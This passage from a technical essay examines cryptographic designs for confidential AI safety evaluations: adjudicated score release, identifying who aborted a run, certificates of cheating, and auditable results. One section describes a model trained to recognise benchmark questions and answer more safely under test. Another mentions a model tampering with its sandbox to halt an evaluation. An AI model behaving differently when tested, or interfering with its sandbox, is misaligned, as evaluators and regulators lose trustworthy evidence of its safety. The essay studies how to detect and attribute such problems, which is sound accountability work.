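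*Finite-state analysis of two contract signing protocols* (2002) found that the abuse-free protocol did not fully provide accountability, because a negligent or corrupt third party could treat someone unfairly and the victim might be unable to prove it. The paper proposes a repair.

### From signatures to computed results

In 2000, Cachin and Camenisch extended the optimistic approach from exchanging existing items to computing a joint result from secret inputs. Either party may quit at any time, and the computation remains fair to the other, even on a network with unlimited delays. The parties prove efficiently that they are following the protocol, so the third party doesn't have to supervise.

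*Oblivious and Fair Server-Aided Two-Party Computation* (Herzberg and Shulman, 2010) reduces the third party's job to decryption. The protocol needs some prior set-up and a trusted service with a known public key that decrypts on request when something fails. An enclave evaluation could use such a service, since the evaluation's remaining problem is mostly delivering the result.

Adding recipients makes a protocol longer. In *Optimal Fair Computation*, Guerraoui and Wang calculated the minimum number of messages when all parties but one may be malicious. They related it to the length of the shortest sequence that contains the parties in every possible order, with gaps allowed. If each letter stands for a party, two parties need three letters (ABA), three need seven (such as ABACABA), and four need twelve. The extra messages matter if a regulator or several treaty partners are also due to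 receive the score.

### A score that the adjudicator can release but not read

The parties can give the decryption service's job to their adjudicator, who has a public key *pk*₍A₎. Suppose the developer hosts the enclave, and both parties are due to receive the score s. As in the time-locked version, the enclave encrypts the score once for each party, but here it seals both ciphertexts for the adjudicator:

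c₁ = Enc(*pk*₍D₎, s), c₂ = Enc(*pk*₍E₎, s)

P = Enc(*pk*₍A₎, L ‖ c₁ ‖ c₂)

L identifies the run, and the enclave signs L together with P. An adjudicator that opens P finds two more ciphertexts, which it can't read. Like a commitment, the encryption needs fresh randomness to keep the adjudicator from guessing the score. Attestation replaces the 40 coin tosses as evidence that the real score is inside, unless somebody has stolen an attestation key.

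The enclave would then release the score in three steps:

1. It sends P to both parties.
2. The evaluator returns a signed receipt for P.
3. The enclave sends c₁ to the developer and c₂ to the evaluator.

Either party can ask the adjudicator to resolve the run by sending it P. The adjudicator then opens P and sends each party its ciphertext. Only the evaluator can ask to abort. If the developer could also abort, it could do so secretly, collect c₁ in step 3, block c₂ and leave the evaluator with a package that the adjudicator would refuse to open. An evaluator that has signed a receipt should never abort, because it would lose its protection.

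When both sides are honest, the three steps finish in seconds. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 16% of the prompts, below the limit of 18%. Both parties decrypt the 16% figure, and the adjudicator never learns of the run.

Suppose the score is 23%, and the developer reads c₁, blocks c₂ and switches off the machine. The evaluator already has P, so it sends P to the adjudicator. The adjudicator checks the enclave's signature, confirms that nobody has aborted run L, records the run as resolved and removes the outer layer. The evaluator gets c₂ and reads 23%. The developer has gained only the time the adjudicator took to respond, though that could be a weekend if the developer switches off the machine on a Friday evening and the adjudicator works only on weekdays.

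In the third case, a network fault stops P from reaching the evaluator, who waits an hour and then asks to abort. Meanwhile the developer, who has P but no receipt, asks to resolve. If the abort request arrives first, the adjudicator sends both parties a signed abort notice and will never open P. The developer can't read the score either, because the enclave won't release c₁ without the evaluator's receipt. If the resolve request arrives first, both parties get the score, even though the evaluator asked to abort.

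The theorem of Chadha and colleagues applies to that hour. If the developer had blocked P itself, it alone could have decided for an hour whether the run produced a result. It couldn't have based that decision on the score, but it could have waited to see whether a rival released a model that day. A shorter wait would reduce this advantage but send more harmless network faults to the adjudicator.

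If only the evaluator is due to receive the score, P contains only c₂, and the developer needs something else in return. Zhou describes certified mail as exchanging a message for a token that proves receipt, and the evaluator's receipt for P works in much the same way. An evaluator that has signed the receipt and hasn't aborted can always get the score, so it can't credibly claim that the run never produced one.

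### Choosing an adjudicator and splitting its key

Two companies could appoint an auditor or a standards body as adjudicator. Rival states may not find a single institution both accept, but they can split the adjudicator's private key among several institutions. Threshold decryption lets any q of the n institutions open a package together, much as 13 of the League of Entropy's nodes can sign a round.

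Suppose the developer chooses two bodies, the evaluator chooses two, and they choose a fifth jointly, with three shares required to open a package. Neither party's two bodies can open a package alone or prevent the other three from doing so. But a party that wins over the fifth body can do both. With three jointly chosen bodies and four of seven shares required, a party would have to win over two of the three.

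Splitting the key complicates the rule that the first request wins. With five bodies, two might receive the abort request first and another two the resolve request. If the fifth is offline, neither request gets the three votes it needs. If the fifth is dishonest, it can vote for both, and then one side gets an abort notice while the other gets the score. The bodies can avoid both problems by accepting only requests that the parties have posted to a witnessed log and acting on whichever entry comes first.

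Adjudicators also have to keep records. Shmatikov and Mitchell note that the contract protocol requires the third party to keep a permanent database of every run it has aborted or resolved. An adjudicator that lost its records might open a package for a run it had already aborted. Asokan and colleagues suggest eventually deleting old entries, which would be safe if each label L included a date after which the adjudicator would no longer open the package.

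All these protocols assume that the third party eventually answers, so the parties need a rule for when it doesn't. Treating an unanswered request as a failed run would reward a developer who had already read its copy. A stand-in adjudicator helps only if it can see what the first one decided. Otherwise a party could abort with one adjudicator and resolve with the other.

The parties could also time-lock a second copy of c₁ and c₂ for, say, 30 days. If the enclave posts this copy to the log before releasing anything else, both sides can read the score on the release date even if the adjudicator no longer exists. But aborting the run after that posting would no longer prevent the score from coming out.

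### Whether the difficulty has only moved

A sceptic could say that this replaces one hard problem with another. The developer and the evaluator needed a fair protocol because they didn't trust each other, and now they need a third party they both trust. If they had one, it could run the whole test.

The developer and the evaluator don't have to trust the adjudicator with very much. A third party who ran the whole test would have to handle the weights and the questions, but the adjudicator sees neither. It also can't read the score, or invent one without the enclave's signature. It has less work to do, too. If there are a thousand evaluations a year and one in fifty breaks down at the release stage, it handles 20 cases. Few of these should involve deliberate cheating, because a developer who goes silent at that stage can expect the evaluator to get the score anyway.

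An adjudicator can still favour one side. It could secretly open P for the evaluator and send the developer nothing, or falsely tell the evaluator that an abort had come first. Signing contradictory answers would expose it. Failure to answer is harder to punish, and Shmatikov and Mitchell report that the designers promised accountability only if somebody can force the third party to answer every request. Posting requests to a log at least lets everyone see how long each one has gone unanswered. The adjudicator doesn't have to decide whether either party cheated before releasing a score.

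The reply is convincing for two companies that can sue an adjudicator or replace it for the next contract. It is weaker for states, since a government might suspect that its rival had won over the neutral members of any panel. Even so, a corrupt panel could only make the exchange unfair, while a corrupt mediator with access to everything could leak a dangerous model.

A neutral host can keep the machine running through the test, which an adjudicator with only a key can't do. But a host has physical access to the chip, so a state might accept an institution as adjudicator but refuse it as host. If the institution only adjudicates, one of the parties still controls the machine and could stop the test before the enclave has sealed any score.

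## Working out who stopped a failed evaluation

If the machine goes down halfway through the test, the enclave has sealed no score for an adjudicator to open. The parties then need to know who was responsible. In cryptography, a protocol with identifiable abort guarantees that they can find out. *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort* (Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas, 2014) began the systematic study of this guarantee.

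The definition of security with identifiable abort adds one command to the ideal world. A cheating participant can end the computation by sending the trusted party (abort, i), where i is the number of a participant. If participant i is cheating, the trusted party tells every honest participant that i caused the failure. Otherwise it ignores the command. So whenever a protocol that meets this definition fails, all honest participants correctly name the same cheat.

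A large group can then expel the culprit and start again. As Cohen and colleagues explain, a group using a fair protocol of this kind gets its result within t + 1 attempts if it has at most t cheats. Two rivals can't recover this way, because an evaluator who expels the developer has no model left to test. For them, identifying the culprit mainly helps decide who pays a penalty and who owes outsiders an explanation.

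### Why an outsider can't tell who went silent

With only two parties, identifying who stopped the evaluation looks trivial. Ishai and colleagues describe their protocols in timed rounds, in which every message arrives before the next round begins. An evaluator who followed the rules and received nothing therefore knows that the developer sent nothing, and no other honest party has to agree.

A regulator who wasn't involved knows much less. Suppose the developer hosts the enclave and the parties have agreed on three private messages: the evaluator's encrypted questions by 10:00, the enclave's confirmation that it has them by 10:15, and the enclave's sealed result by 16:00. At 10:30 the regulator gets two complaints. The evaluator says it sent the questions at 9:52 and heard nothing back. The developer says no questions came, so the enclave had nothing to run.

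Perhaps the developer deleted the questions, or perhaps the evaluator never sent them. In both cases the evaluator can show a signed message dated 9:52, because it can sign such a message at any time and put any date on it. In both cases the developer can show an inbox with nothing in it. If F₁ and F₂ are the files that the regulator sees in the two cases, and V is any rule for turning files into a verdict, then

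F₁ = F₂, so V(F₁) = V(F₂)

A rule that blames the developer when it is guilty also blames it when it is innocent.

Signed receipts help only a party that gets them, and a developer who plans to deny receiving the questions won't sign one. Signatures can expose a party that sends a malformed message, but not one that sends nothing, because then there is no signed message to use as evidence.

False accusations are a recognised weakness in other systems too. *TAPAS* (2026) presents a protocol in which two servers add up private data from many clients. In some earlier designs, according to the paper, a server could halt the whole computation by falsely reporting a failure, and no one could prove who was responsible. *TAPAS* adds digital signatures so that every abort comes with evidence against a particular client or server.

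On a real network, even the honest party may not know what happened. *On Identifiable Aborts* (2022), a sceptical blog post, points out that a silent participant may have crashed or lost its connection. If a fault cuts two machines off from the rest, each group may appear to the other to have failed. An attacker can also make a participant appear to have quit by flooding its connection with traffic.

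On a network without time limits, a slow party looks like one that has quit. Appan, Heath and Ren (2026) prove in *Asynchronous MPC with Abort* that, on such networks, the honest parties can't be guaranteed to all succeed or all fail unless fewer than a third of the participants are corrupt. A developer, an evaluator and a regulator, one of whom may cheat, don't meet that condition, because one of three is exactly a third. The result holds even if the protocol is only required to work when everyone is honest and nobody is slow. Appan and colleagues therefore propose a separate definition of identifiable abort for networks without time limits.

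### Posting every message by a deadline

If everyone in a room has to announce their favourite food, it is obvious who hasn't spoken. *On Identifiable Aborts* uses this example to show why identifying who aborted seems easy. The example works because everyone in the room hears the same announcements. The equivalent for computers is a broadcast channel, and Cohen and colleagues note that identifiable abort is not achievable in general without one.

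A witnessed log, which nobody can quietly alter, can serve as the room. Each party posts its messages there by an agreed deadline instead of sending them privately. For the same exchange, the rules would be:

| Deadline | What has to be in the record | Who is responsible if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The questions, encrypted for the enclave | Evaluator |
| 10:15 | The enclave's signed confirmation that the questions match the evaluator's commitment | Developer, as host |
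| 16:00 | The sealed result | Developer, as host |

Suppose the evaluator posts its questions at 9:52, the enclave confirms them at 10:06, and the 16:00 deadline passes without a result. A regulator who reads the record can see that the evaluator did everything it had to do before the 10:00 deadline. If the evaluator had posted no questions by then, the regulator could see that too, and the evaluator couldn't claim that the developer had deleted them.

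The questions have to be in the record. If the evaluator posted only a hash and sent the questions privately, the two sides could still argue about the private delivery. A set of 400 encrypted questions is small enough to post, and a confidential ledger can limit who reads them. If the evaluator posted junk, the enclave would post a signed notice that it didn't match the commitment. According to Ishai and colleagues, earlier protocols handled this by making participants prove publicly that they had followed the rules, without revealing anything else; here attestation replaces those proofs.

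The signature on every post also needs to cover a run number. Otherwise somebody could copy a signed message from an earlier run and make its author appear to have cheated in this one.

*On Identifiable Aborts* also discusses what to do with an invalid signature, which its author calls a trick question. Anyone could have written the message, so punishing the supposed sender is unfair. But if the protocol stops whenever an invalid signature appears, anyone can stop it. With deadlines, the parties can ignore an invalid post and wait for a valid one until time runs out.

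### Blocked connections, biased operators and disputed clocks

A party can miss a deadline because somebody cut it off from the record. If the developer floods the evaluator's connection just before the deadline, the evaluator may appear to have quit. Flooding is conspicuous, so the evaluator can probably show that it happened, though not who did it. Posting early and having a second route to the record make the attack harder. The enclave has no second route because all its traffic goes through the host, so it is reasonable to hold the host responsible for that connection.

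Innocent faults will also cause some missed deadlines. If each of the three posts has a 1% chance of arriving late because of an ordinary network problem, about 3% of honest runs will end with a party wrongly blamed. A second, independent connection for each post would reduce this to about 0.03%. *On Identifiable Aborts* is sceptical of automatic penalties because an attacker might get an honest party punished, which would be worse than an unpunished abort. It recommends a human investigation instead.

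The record's operator can favour one side by refusing the other's entries. Witnesses, who check only for changed or deleted entries, wouldn't notice. To prevent this, the parties could name three independent operators and count a message as posted if it appears in any of their logs. An operator that wanted to block the evaluator's messages would then need the help of the other two.

This rule would let a single corrupt operator backdate a late message by claiming that it arrived on time. The parties can prevent this by tying deadlines to checkpoints, so that "by 10:00" means "included in the log's 10:00 checkpoint", which independent witnesses also sign. An entry that isn't in that checkpoint is late, whatever time the operator wrote on it.

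The evaluator's clock may read 9:59 when the operator's reads 10:02, so the parties should use neither to decide whether 10:00 has passed. Each witness can add its own time when it signs, and the rule can use the median. With 11 signatures, up to five witnesses can lie without pushing the median outside the range of the times the honest witnesses gave. The parties should still leave a few minutes' margin, because honest clocks differ slightly.

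### What evidence survives each kind of stop

Deadlines at 10:15 and 16:00 leave a gap of almost six hours in which the enclave could stop for many reasons. The enclave can narrow this gap by posting a heartbeat, a short signed message, every minute:

Bᵢ = (L, i, R, Eᵢ), σᵢ = Sign(*sk*ₑ, Bᵢ)

Here L is the run's label, i is the heartbeat's number, R is the root hash in the log's latest checkpoint, and Eᵢ is an encrypted note of how many prompts are finished. The host can't collect heartbeats in advance and release them after switching the machine off, because nobody could have known R earlier. The progress note is encrypted because the model's pace could reveal something about the score.

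An enclave should pause if it can't get proof that its heartbeats are reaching the log. Otherwise, the host could cut it off and let it finish in secret. If the enclave regains its connection, it can post a signed note that it was running but cut off, for example from 12:07 to 12:31. If it never returns, it may have crashed, lost power or lost its connection for good, and the heartbeats alone aren't enough to tell which.

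When the enclave's supervising program stops in an orderly way, it can also post an exit notice naming the program that failed or the check that caused the halt. The table covers eight causes and assumes that all these posts are in use and that nobody has stolen the attestation key.

| Cause of the stop | Evidence that may survive | Whom it can clear |
|---|---|---|
| Developer withholds its weights or approval | A missing post | Evaluator |
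| Evaluator withholds its questions or approval | A missing post | Developer |
| A party that hosts the machine switches it off | Heartbeats that end without an exit notice | The other party |
| An outside cloud provider stops the machine | The provider's record of commands, and complaints from its other customers | Both parties, if neither gave the command |
| Hardware fault | Error reports from the machine, and failures on neighbouring machines | Both parties, if neither runs the machine |
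| Software error | An exit notice, the last checkpoint and a rerun that crashes at the same prompt | The host, and the party whose code was working |
| Automatic halt after a failed check | A signed notice naming the check | Anyone who couldn't have affected what the check measures |
| The tested model's own behaviour | An encrypted record of the model's actions, kept outside its sandbox | The host, and the evaluator if its test worked as agreed |

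Most of this evidence is more reliable for ruling out a party than for showing who was at fault. For example, if the developer hosts the enclave and its heartbeats stop, the evaluator is cleared, but the cause could be a power cut or the developer shutting the machine down.

How far a provider's records can be trusted depends on its relationship to the developer. If a neutral company's records showed that somebody logged in to the developer's account and shut the machine down at 12:07, that would clear the evaluator. But in the Gemini pilot that Trask and colleagues ran, the provider was the developer's parent company. Such a provider's records are convincing if they implicate the developer, but much less so if they clear it. The provider can at least rule out later editing by posting a hash of its records every hour, before any dispute arises.

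PySyft, the software OpenMined supplied for the pilot, could provide similar records for the steps before the run. If it posted a signed entry for each upload and approval, a missing approval would be easy to tell from a crash.

Software errors are harder to assign, because one party's material can crash the other's program. Suppose the grading code runs out of memory on an answer of 200,000 words. The exit notice lists the evaluator's grading code, but the developer's model wrote the answer. The parties can prevent this dispute by agreeing on limits, such as cutting off every answer at 2,000 words. If a program then crashes on material within the limits, its owner is responsible.

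A rerun from the last checkpoint can help distinguish a software error from a hardware fault. If a second enclave loads the checkpoint and crashes at the same prompt, the program is probably at fault. If it continues normally, the first machine or its host is more likely the cause, although some bugs depend on timing and don't reappear. The checkpoint has to be encrypted under a key that remains available after the first enclave stops. The rerun also has to be logged, because otherwise it could be used to discard a bad score.

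The model may also have stopped the evaluation. It might fill the machine's memory with endless text or, in a hacking test, change the sandbox and set off an automatic halt. The supervising program should therefore run outside the sandbox and post an encrypted copy of each command before carrying it out, so that the model can't erase the record of its last actions.

### The cost of identifying the culprit publicly

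Publicly identifiable abort lets outsiders, such as a regulator who took no part, also learn who caused a failure. In *MPC with Publicly Identifiable Abort from Pseudorandomness and Homomorphic Encryption*, Rivinius (2025) presents such a protocol for outsourced computation, in which clients give encrypted or disguised inputs to several servers that do the work. Rivinius describes it as the first designed for this setting. Checking takes each server a few nanoseconds per operation, and the clients' extra work is about a hundredth of that. For adding up many clients' data, the protocol was more than twice as efficient in the preparation phase as SPDZ, the widely used design it builds on, and up to 18% faster afterwards.

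Suppose a language model does 10 billion multiplications per word and writes 56,000 words over the 400 prompts. At 3 nanoseconds each, checking all 560 trillion multiplications would take about 19 days on one server, in addition to the much heavier work of running the model under cryptography. Splitting the job among many processors would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work.

Other protocols let the participants identify cheaters with modest overhead. *Cheater Identification on a Budget* reports a preparation phase essentially as efficient as one without identification. In *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort via Vindicating Release*, Cohen, Doerner and colleagues calculate that their changes to two existing building blocks add about 50% to the data sent and three rounds of messages when nothing goes wrong. After an abort, the changes add about 100% and six rounds.

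In their method, participants commit to their random inputs at the start. After a failure, they reveal some of those inputs in an order that lets honest participants clear themselves. Revealing them is safe if they are random numbers that nobody will use again. A developer can't clear itself by revealing its weights, but both parties could use the method for disposable secrets, such as the random bits they use to choose a set of questions.

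Secrecy can also make it harder to identify who caused a failure. *TALUS* (2026), a method for several parties to jointly produce one digital signature, adds a round for assigning blame only after something has gone wrong. It still can't attribute a malformed share of the signature, because a public check would expose a value that has to stay hidden. Attributing this fault requires an additional proof, which the paper leaves to a longer version.

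Posting from an enclave uses far fewer resources than any of these protocols. A ten-hour run with a heartbeat every minute produces 600 posts, or about 600 kilobytes if each is one kilobyte. But a developer with a stolen attestation key could post an exit notice blaming the evaluator's grading code for a crash that never happened.

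## Proofs of cheating that anyone can check

A party that lies has to send something, unlike one that goes silent, and if it signed what it sent, the victim may be able to prove the lie to a regulator. For example, a developer might load a tamer model than the one it sells, or alter the code that counts harmful answers. Either party might also forge a message, such as an exit notice, to blame the other side's program.

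Ordinary secure computation doesn't stop a party from entering a false input. Agrawal, Gascón and colleagues (2021) point out in *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* that a model's owner may have a motive to do so, because meeting safety or fairness requirements can reduce accuracy. In one of their experiments, changing a single parameter made a fair model unfair and more accurate.

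### A fixed chance of being caught

Cryptographers have traditionally planned for two kinds of adversary. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, while a malicious party may do anything. Protocols that withstand malicious parties are much slower. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell proposed a compromise, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. They argued that this describes many companies, politicians and diplomats.

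A protocol has a deterrence factor of ε if the honest party detects any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. In the strictest version of the definition, a party in the ideal world can send the trusted party the command "cheat". With probability ε, the trusted party tells the honest party about the attempt, and the cheater learns nothing. Otherwise, the cheater learns the honest party's secret and chooses the result.

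The usual way to get such a guarantee is cut-and-choose. Suppose the developer and the evaluator use a garbled circuit. This is a scrambled program that one party makes and the other runs on scrambled inputs, learning only the answer. The developer could scramble the wrong program, perhaps one that always reports 16% harmful answers, and the evaluator couldn't tell by looking at it. So the developer makes ten copies, the evaluator picks nine at random, and the developer reveals how it made those nine. If they are all correct, the parties use the tenth. A developer who made one bad copy avoids detection only if the evaluator leaves that copy unchecked, which happens one time in ten.

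The deterrence factor is therefore 9/10 with ten copies and 1/2 with two. Opening the nine copies reveals no secrets, because the developer makes them before either party enters its input.

The developer can also cheat by exploiting the evaluator's abort. To run the circuit, the evaluator collects one key for each bit of its input without showing the developer which key it took. The developer can supply a junk key for the value 1 of some bit. The evaluator then has to stop if that bit is 1 and can continue if it is 0, so the developer learns the bit by seeing whether the evaluator stops.

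To prevent this, the evaluator replaces each bit with m random bits whose XOR is the original. Any m − 1 of them are random, so the developer can learn nothing about the original without tampering with all m, and is then likely to hit a junk key and be caught. With ℓ copies of the circuit, the overall deterrence factor is

ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m))

or exactly 1/2 when ℓ and m are both 3.

Faust, Hazay and colleagues warn that if detection fails, "all bets are off". At a deterrence factor of 9/10, one cheating attempt in ten could go undetected and expose the other side's entire secret. That would be intolerable if the secret were a frontier model's weights. In garbled-circuit protocols of this kind, however, only the party that makes the circuits can cheat this way. The developer should therefore make them, so that undetected cheating could expose the questions but not the weights.

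Aumann and Lindell don't assume that the risk of being caught deters everyone. A government that would accept a scandal to learn a rival's secret might take a one-in-ten chance, or even try repeatedly.

### Why the victim needs proof

An evaluator that opens a spoiled copy knows that the developer cheated, but a regulator can't be sure, because the evaluator could have made up the whole exchange. Asharov and Orlandi observed in *Calling out Cheaters* (2012) that this problem matters most when the parties are unequal, as when a citizen accuses a powerful company. A small nonprofit that accuses a leading AI laboratory is in a similar position.

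Their remedy is covert security with public verifiability. A party that catches a cheat also gets a certificate, a small piece of evidence that any outsider can check. The threat of exposure allows a lower deterrence factor. If an honest run is worth Uₕ to the developer, a successful cheat is worth U꜀ and being caught is worth U_f, honesty pays when

ε > (U꜀ − Uₕ) / (U꜀ − U_f)

For example, suppose Uₕ is zero and a successful cheat is worth $100 million. If being caught costs the developer only this evaluator's trust, worth $25 million, ε must be above 100/125, or 80%, which takes six copies of the circuit, leaving aside the junk-key attack. If being caught causes a public scandal that costs $400 million, ε must be above only 100/500, or 20%, and two copies are enough.

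### Keeping a cheat from quitting when challenged

Asharov and Orlandi give two reasons why having both parties sign every message is not enough to create certificates. First, when the evaluator asks to see the spoiled copy, the developer can quit instead of signing the evidence against itself. Second, a full transcript may reveal the victim's own secrets, since the victim might have to publish a decryption key to show what the incriminating messages contained.

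They deal with the first problem using oblivious transfer, which hides the recipient's choice of message from the sender. In their version, signed oblivious transfer, the message arrives with the sender's signature. With ten copies, it works like this:

1. The developer makes ten copies of the circuit, signs them and sends them.
2. It prepares ten packages. Package 1 opens every copy except copy 1, package 2 opens every copy except copy 2, and so on.
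3. The evaluator picks a package at random through signed oblivious transfer.
4. If an opened copy is wrong, the evaluator has the developer's signature on both the copy and the package that opens it. These form the certificate.

The developer can quit before step 3, but it doesn't yet know which copies the evaluator will check. Quitting after step 3 no longer keeps the evidence from the evaluator.

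The signature also has to cover the package number the evaluator asked for. Suppose the developer spoiled copy 4 and offered package 4 under all ten numbers. An evaluator who asked for package 7 would get nine correct copies, with copy 4 still closed. The evaluator would know that this was the wrong package, but the developer could claim that the evaluator had asked for package 4. If the signature covers the number, the evaluator can show the developer's signature on package 4 labelled as package 7.

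### Protecting an honest party from false charges

A certificate is of little use if a dishonest party can fake one. Asharov and Orlandi therefore add two procedures to the protocol. Blame produces a certificate from the honest party's records. Judgement takes a certificate and returns the name of the party that cheated, or "none" if the certificate is invalid. Anyone can run Judgement without contacting either party. It accepts three kinds of evidence: a circuit that computes the wrong function, a commitment that doesn't open properly, and an input key that doesn't work.

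The definition requires both of the following, where μ is a negligible probability:

Accountability: Pr[Judgement(Cert) = the cheat] > 1 − μ whenever the honest party detects cheating

Defamation-freeness: Pr[Judgement(Cert*) = the honest party] < μ for any certificate Cert* that a dishonest party can produce

Neither is enough alone, because a judge who always answered "none" would never defame anyone but would miss all cheating, and one who always blamed the developer would catch every dishonest developer but also defame the honest ones.

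The certificate must also reveal nothing about the victim's input. Under this definition, the victim sends the certificate to the cheating party, who must learn nothing new from it even when combining it with everything else they saw.

Defamation-freeness depends on each party's signing key staying private. Someone who stole the developer's key could sign a spoiled circuit and frame the developer. Even a genuine certificate doesn't show whether a circuit was wrong because of fraud or a programming error in the developer's software, so the parties may want a lighter penalty for a first offence.

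### Smaller certificates and cheaper checks

Computation in Asharov and Orlandi's protocol takes about 1/ε times as long as in a protocol that is secure only against semi-honest parties. Public verifiability itself adds little overhead. Later work mainly made the signed transfers more efficient or removed them. Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin report in *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability* that Kolesnikov and Malozemoff found a way to produce many signed transfers from a few computationally intensive ones, and that Hong and colleagues used ordinary oblivious transfer instead. Certificates in Hong and colleagues' 2019 protocol are smaller than 400 bytes.

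Hong and colleagues also require each party to derive all its random choices during the protocol from a recorded starting value, so a judge can recompute every message the party should have sent and compare it with what the party signed.

Damgård and colleagues use the same idea to convert any semi-honest two-party protocol into a publicly verifiable one. Each side splits its secret into m random pieces and simulates m participants, who hold one piece each. All 2m participants then run the semi-honest protocol. Through oblivious transfer, each side obtains the starting values and inputs of t of the other's participants, without revealing which, and checks their messages. With m = 10 and t = 5, a party that makes one participant misbehave is caught half the time. The other five pieces stay hidden, so each side's secret is safe.

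The participants also keep the result in pieces until the end. Otherwise, a simple protocol might reveal it one bit at a time, and a developer could read the first few bits before deciding whether to cheat.

Agrawal and colleagues designed a check for model swaps. The developer commits to its model by sending a hash of it for every index in an agreed set. During the later joint computation, the evaluator secretly picks one index, and the computation uses that index to hash the model in use and returns the result. A swapped model gives a wrong hash for nearly half the indices or more, so the evaluator catches the swap with probability just under ½. In their tests, the check ran 60 times as fast as one based on the standard hash function SHA-3 and used a thirty-sixth of the communication.

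Committing to an input of a million bits took up to 15 minutes. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has 16 billion bits, so committing to it could take more than five months if the time grew in proportion. Hashing the weights inside an enclave is far quicker, but then the check depends on trusting the chip.

### Auditing the answer itself

A certificate of cheating requires somebody to catch the cheat and report it, which won't happen if the developer and the evaluator both want a false score. Publicly auditable computation, which Baum, Damgård and Orlandi introduced in 2014, lets an outsider check the result directly. The audit exposes a wrong result even if every participant is dishonest. The inputs stay secret as long as at least one participant is honest.

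The method relies on commitments that people can add together without opening them. To commit to a number x, a participant picks a random number r and posts

C(x, r) = gˣhʳ

where g and h are fixed public values. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum:

C(x₁, r₁) × C(x₂, r₂) = C(x₁ + x₂, r₁ + r₂)

Suppose two laboratories test the same model on 200 prompts each and want to publish only their combined count of harmful answers. One finds 41 and the other 31. Each posts a commitment to its count, and together they announce the total, 72, along with r₁ + r₂. An outsider multiplies the two commitments and checks that the product equals C(72, r₁ + r₂). If the laboratories had announced 62, the check would have failed. The outsider never learns how the 72 were divided.

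The same approach extends to multiplication, using some random values prepared in advance, and so to computations in general. It can show that the total follows from the numbers the laboratories committed to, but not that the first laboratory really found 41 harmful answers.

An audit can also fail without identifying who was responsible. *Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation* (2022) aims to let anyone check the result and identify a malicious party, and to prevent that party from forcing a restart. *Honorific Security* argues that public auditability alone is too weak a deterrent and that protocols with stronger accountability need heavy computation. It instead proposes an outside arbiter who can identify the cheater if a dispute arises.

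### Signed lies in an enclave evaluation

Certificates are also useful in enclave evaluations, which don't use garbled circuits. Attestation replaces the opened copies as evidence that the right program is running, and two contradictory signed statements can serve as the certificate. An outsider can check it with only the statements and the public keys.

| Evidence | What the outsider checks | Whom it incriminates |
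|---|---|---|
| The developer's signed report of 16% to customers and 23% to a regulator for run 3 | Both signatures, the same run number and different scores | Developer |
| Two enclave keys that the host registered for run 3 | The host's signature on each key, and both attestations | Host |
| An evaluator's signed claim that the score was 23%, and the enclave's signed commitment, which opens to 16% | The signatures, and that hashing the revealed random number with 16% gives the commitment | Evaluator |

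The second row needs careful design to prevent anyone from framing the host, because an attestation doesn't show who operates the machine. Suppose the developer hosts run 3. A hostile evaluator could rent another machine, start the same software there and label it "run 3". The evaluator would then have two genuine attestations for one run and could accuse the developer of secretly starting a second enclave.

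The parties can prevent this by requiring the host to sign the run number L together with the enclave's public key:

σₕ = Sign(*sk*ₕ, L ‖ *pk*ₑ)

The evaluator can't produce this signature for its rented machine. The rules should also require a new run number, approved by both parties, after every restart. Otherwise, an honest host could end up with two registered keys for the same run after a power cut, because restarting creates a new key pair.

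Two different scores signed by the enclave itself are harder to interpret. Software that signs one score per run should never produce them. Possible causes include a bug, a rollback (if the software saves its signing key), and someone using a stolen key. The evidence shows that the run is unreliable, but not who is responsible. A party can't blame the chip maker for a statement it signed itself, so an outsider should give more weight to a party's own signature than to the enclave's, particularly on chips with known attestation flaws.

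If a developer swaps the model before a run, the uploaded file fails the enclave's check against the published commitment, and the run never starts. Anyone can verify this mismatch without seeing the weights if the developer signs the hash of its encrypted upload and the enclave signs a notice that the upload with that hash failed the check. Without the developer's signature, a host could replace the upload with junk and make the developer look guilty.

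A developer can commit to a model and still swap it for another after the test. If customers receive a signed statement containing the hash of the model they are using, they or an auditor can compare it with the tested model's hash, and a mismatch is evidence of deception. If the developer only provides answers over the internet, customers may have nothing signed to compare.

### Honest signatures on a misleading test

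All these proofs show whether a party broke a rule that a program can check. If x is the committed model, q the committed questions and f the agreed evaluation program, an outsider can check whether the published result y equals f(x, q). The proofs don't show whether x and q were suitable.

The most serious gap is a model that behaves differently when it is being tested. Suppose a developer trains its model to recognise test questions, so that it gives harmful answers to 20% of ordinary requests but only 4% of questions that look like a benchmark. The developer commits to this model, uploads it and sells the same file. The enclave correctly reports 4%, every hash matches, and no signed statement is false. The same could happen if training produced this behaviour unintentionally.

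An evaluator could disguise some questions as ordinary requests and compare the two rates. A large difference would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't be a certificate of cheating. The disguised questions might have been harder to recognise as dangerous, and a signature can't show what the developer intended.

An evaluator can mislead just as effectively with badly chosen questions. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 30% of hacking questions and 10% of all others. If 100 of a test's 400 questions are about hacking, the model scores 15%, which is below the 18% limit. If 300 are, it scores 25% and fails. A commitment shows that the evaluator chose the questions before the run, but not whether it chose them to make the model fail.

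A program can check part of this problem if the parties agree on the number of questions per subject and have the enclave draw them at random from a committed pool. An evaluator who supplied 300 hacking questions would then break a written rule. But someone who understands hacking still has to judge whether the questions in the pool are realistic and whether those labelled "hacking" actually test hacking.

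## How an adjudicator decides a dispute without seeing secrets

Signatures alone can't settle every accusation. Suppose an enclave reports that a model gave harmful answers to 92 of 400 questions, or 23%, against a limit of 18%, and the developer disputes the figure. The evidence is the weights, questions and answers, which the parties used an enclave to keep secret, and an adjudicator who saw them could leak them.

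### Repeating the test for a one-word answer

The adjudicator can have a fresh enclave repeat the test. Each party uploads its secret again, and the enclave checks it against the published commitment as before. The enclave runs the model on the questions and compares the new answers with those on record. It then releases "matches" or "does not match" and deletes everything else. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes a similar check for data centres, in which an auditor picks declared work at random and has an enclave repeat it. (TEE, for trusted execution environment, is another name for an enclave.)

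The original enclave must have committed to every answer as well as to the count, because a different model could give different answers and still reach 92. The fresh enclave should use a processor from a different manufacturer, so that someone with one stolen attestation key can't fake both runs.

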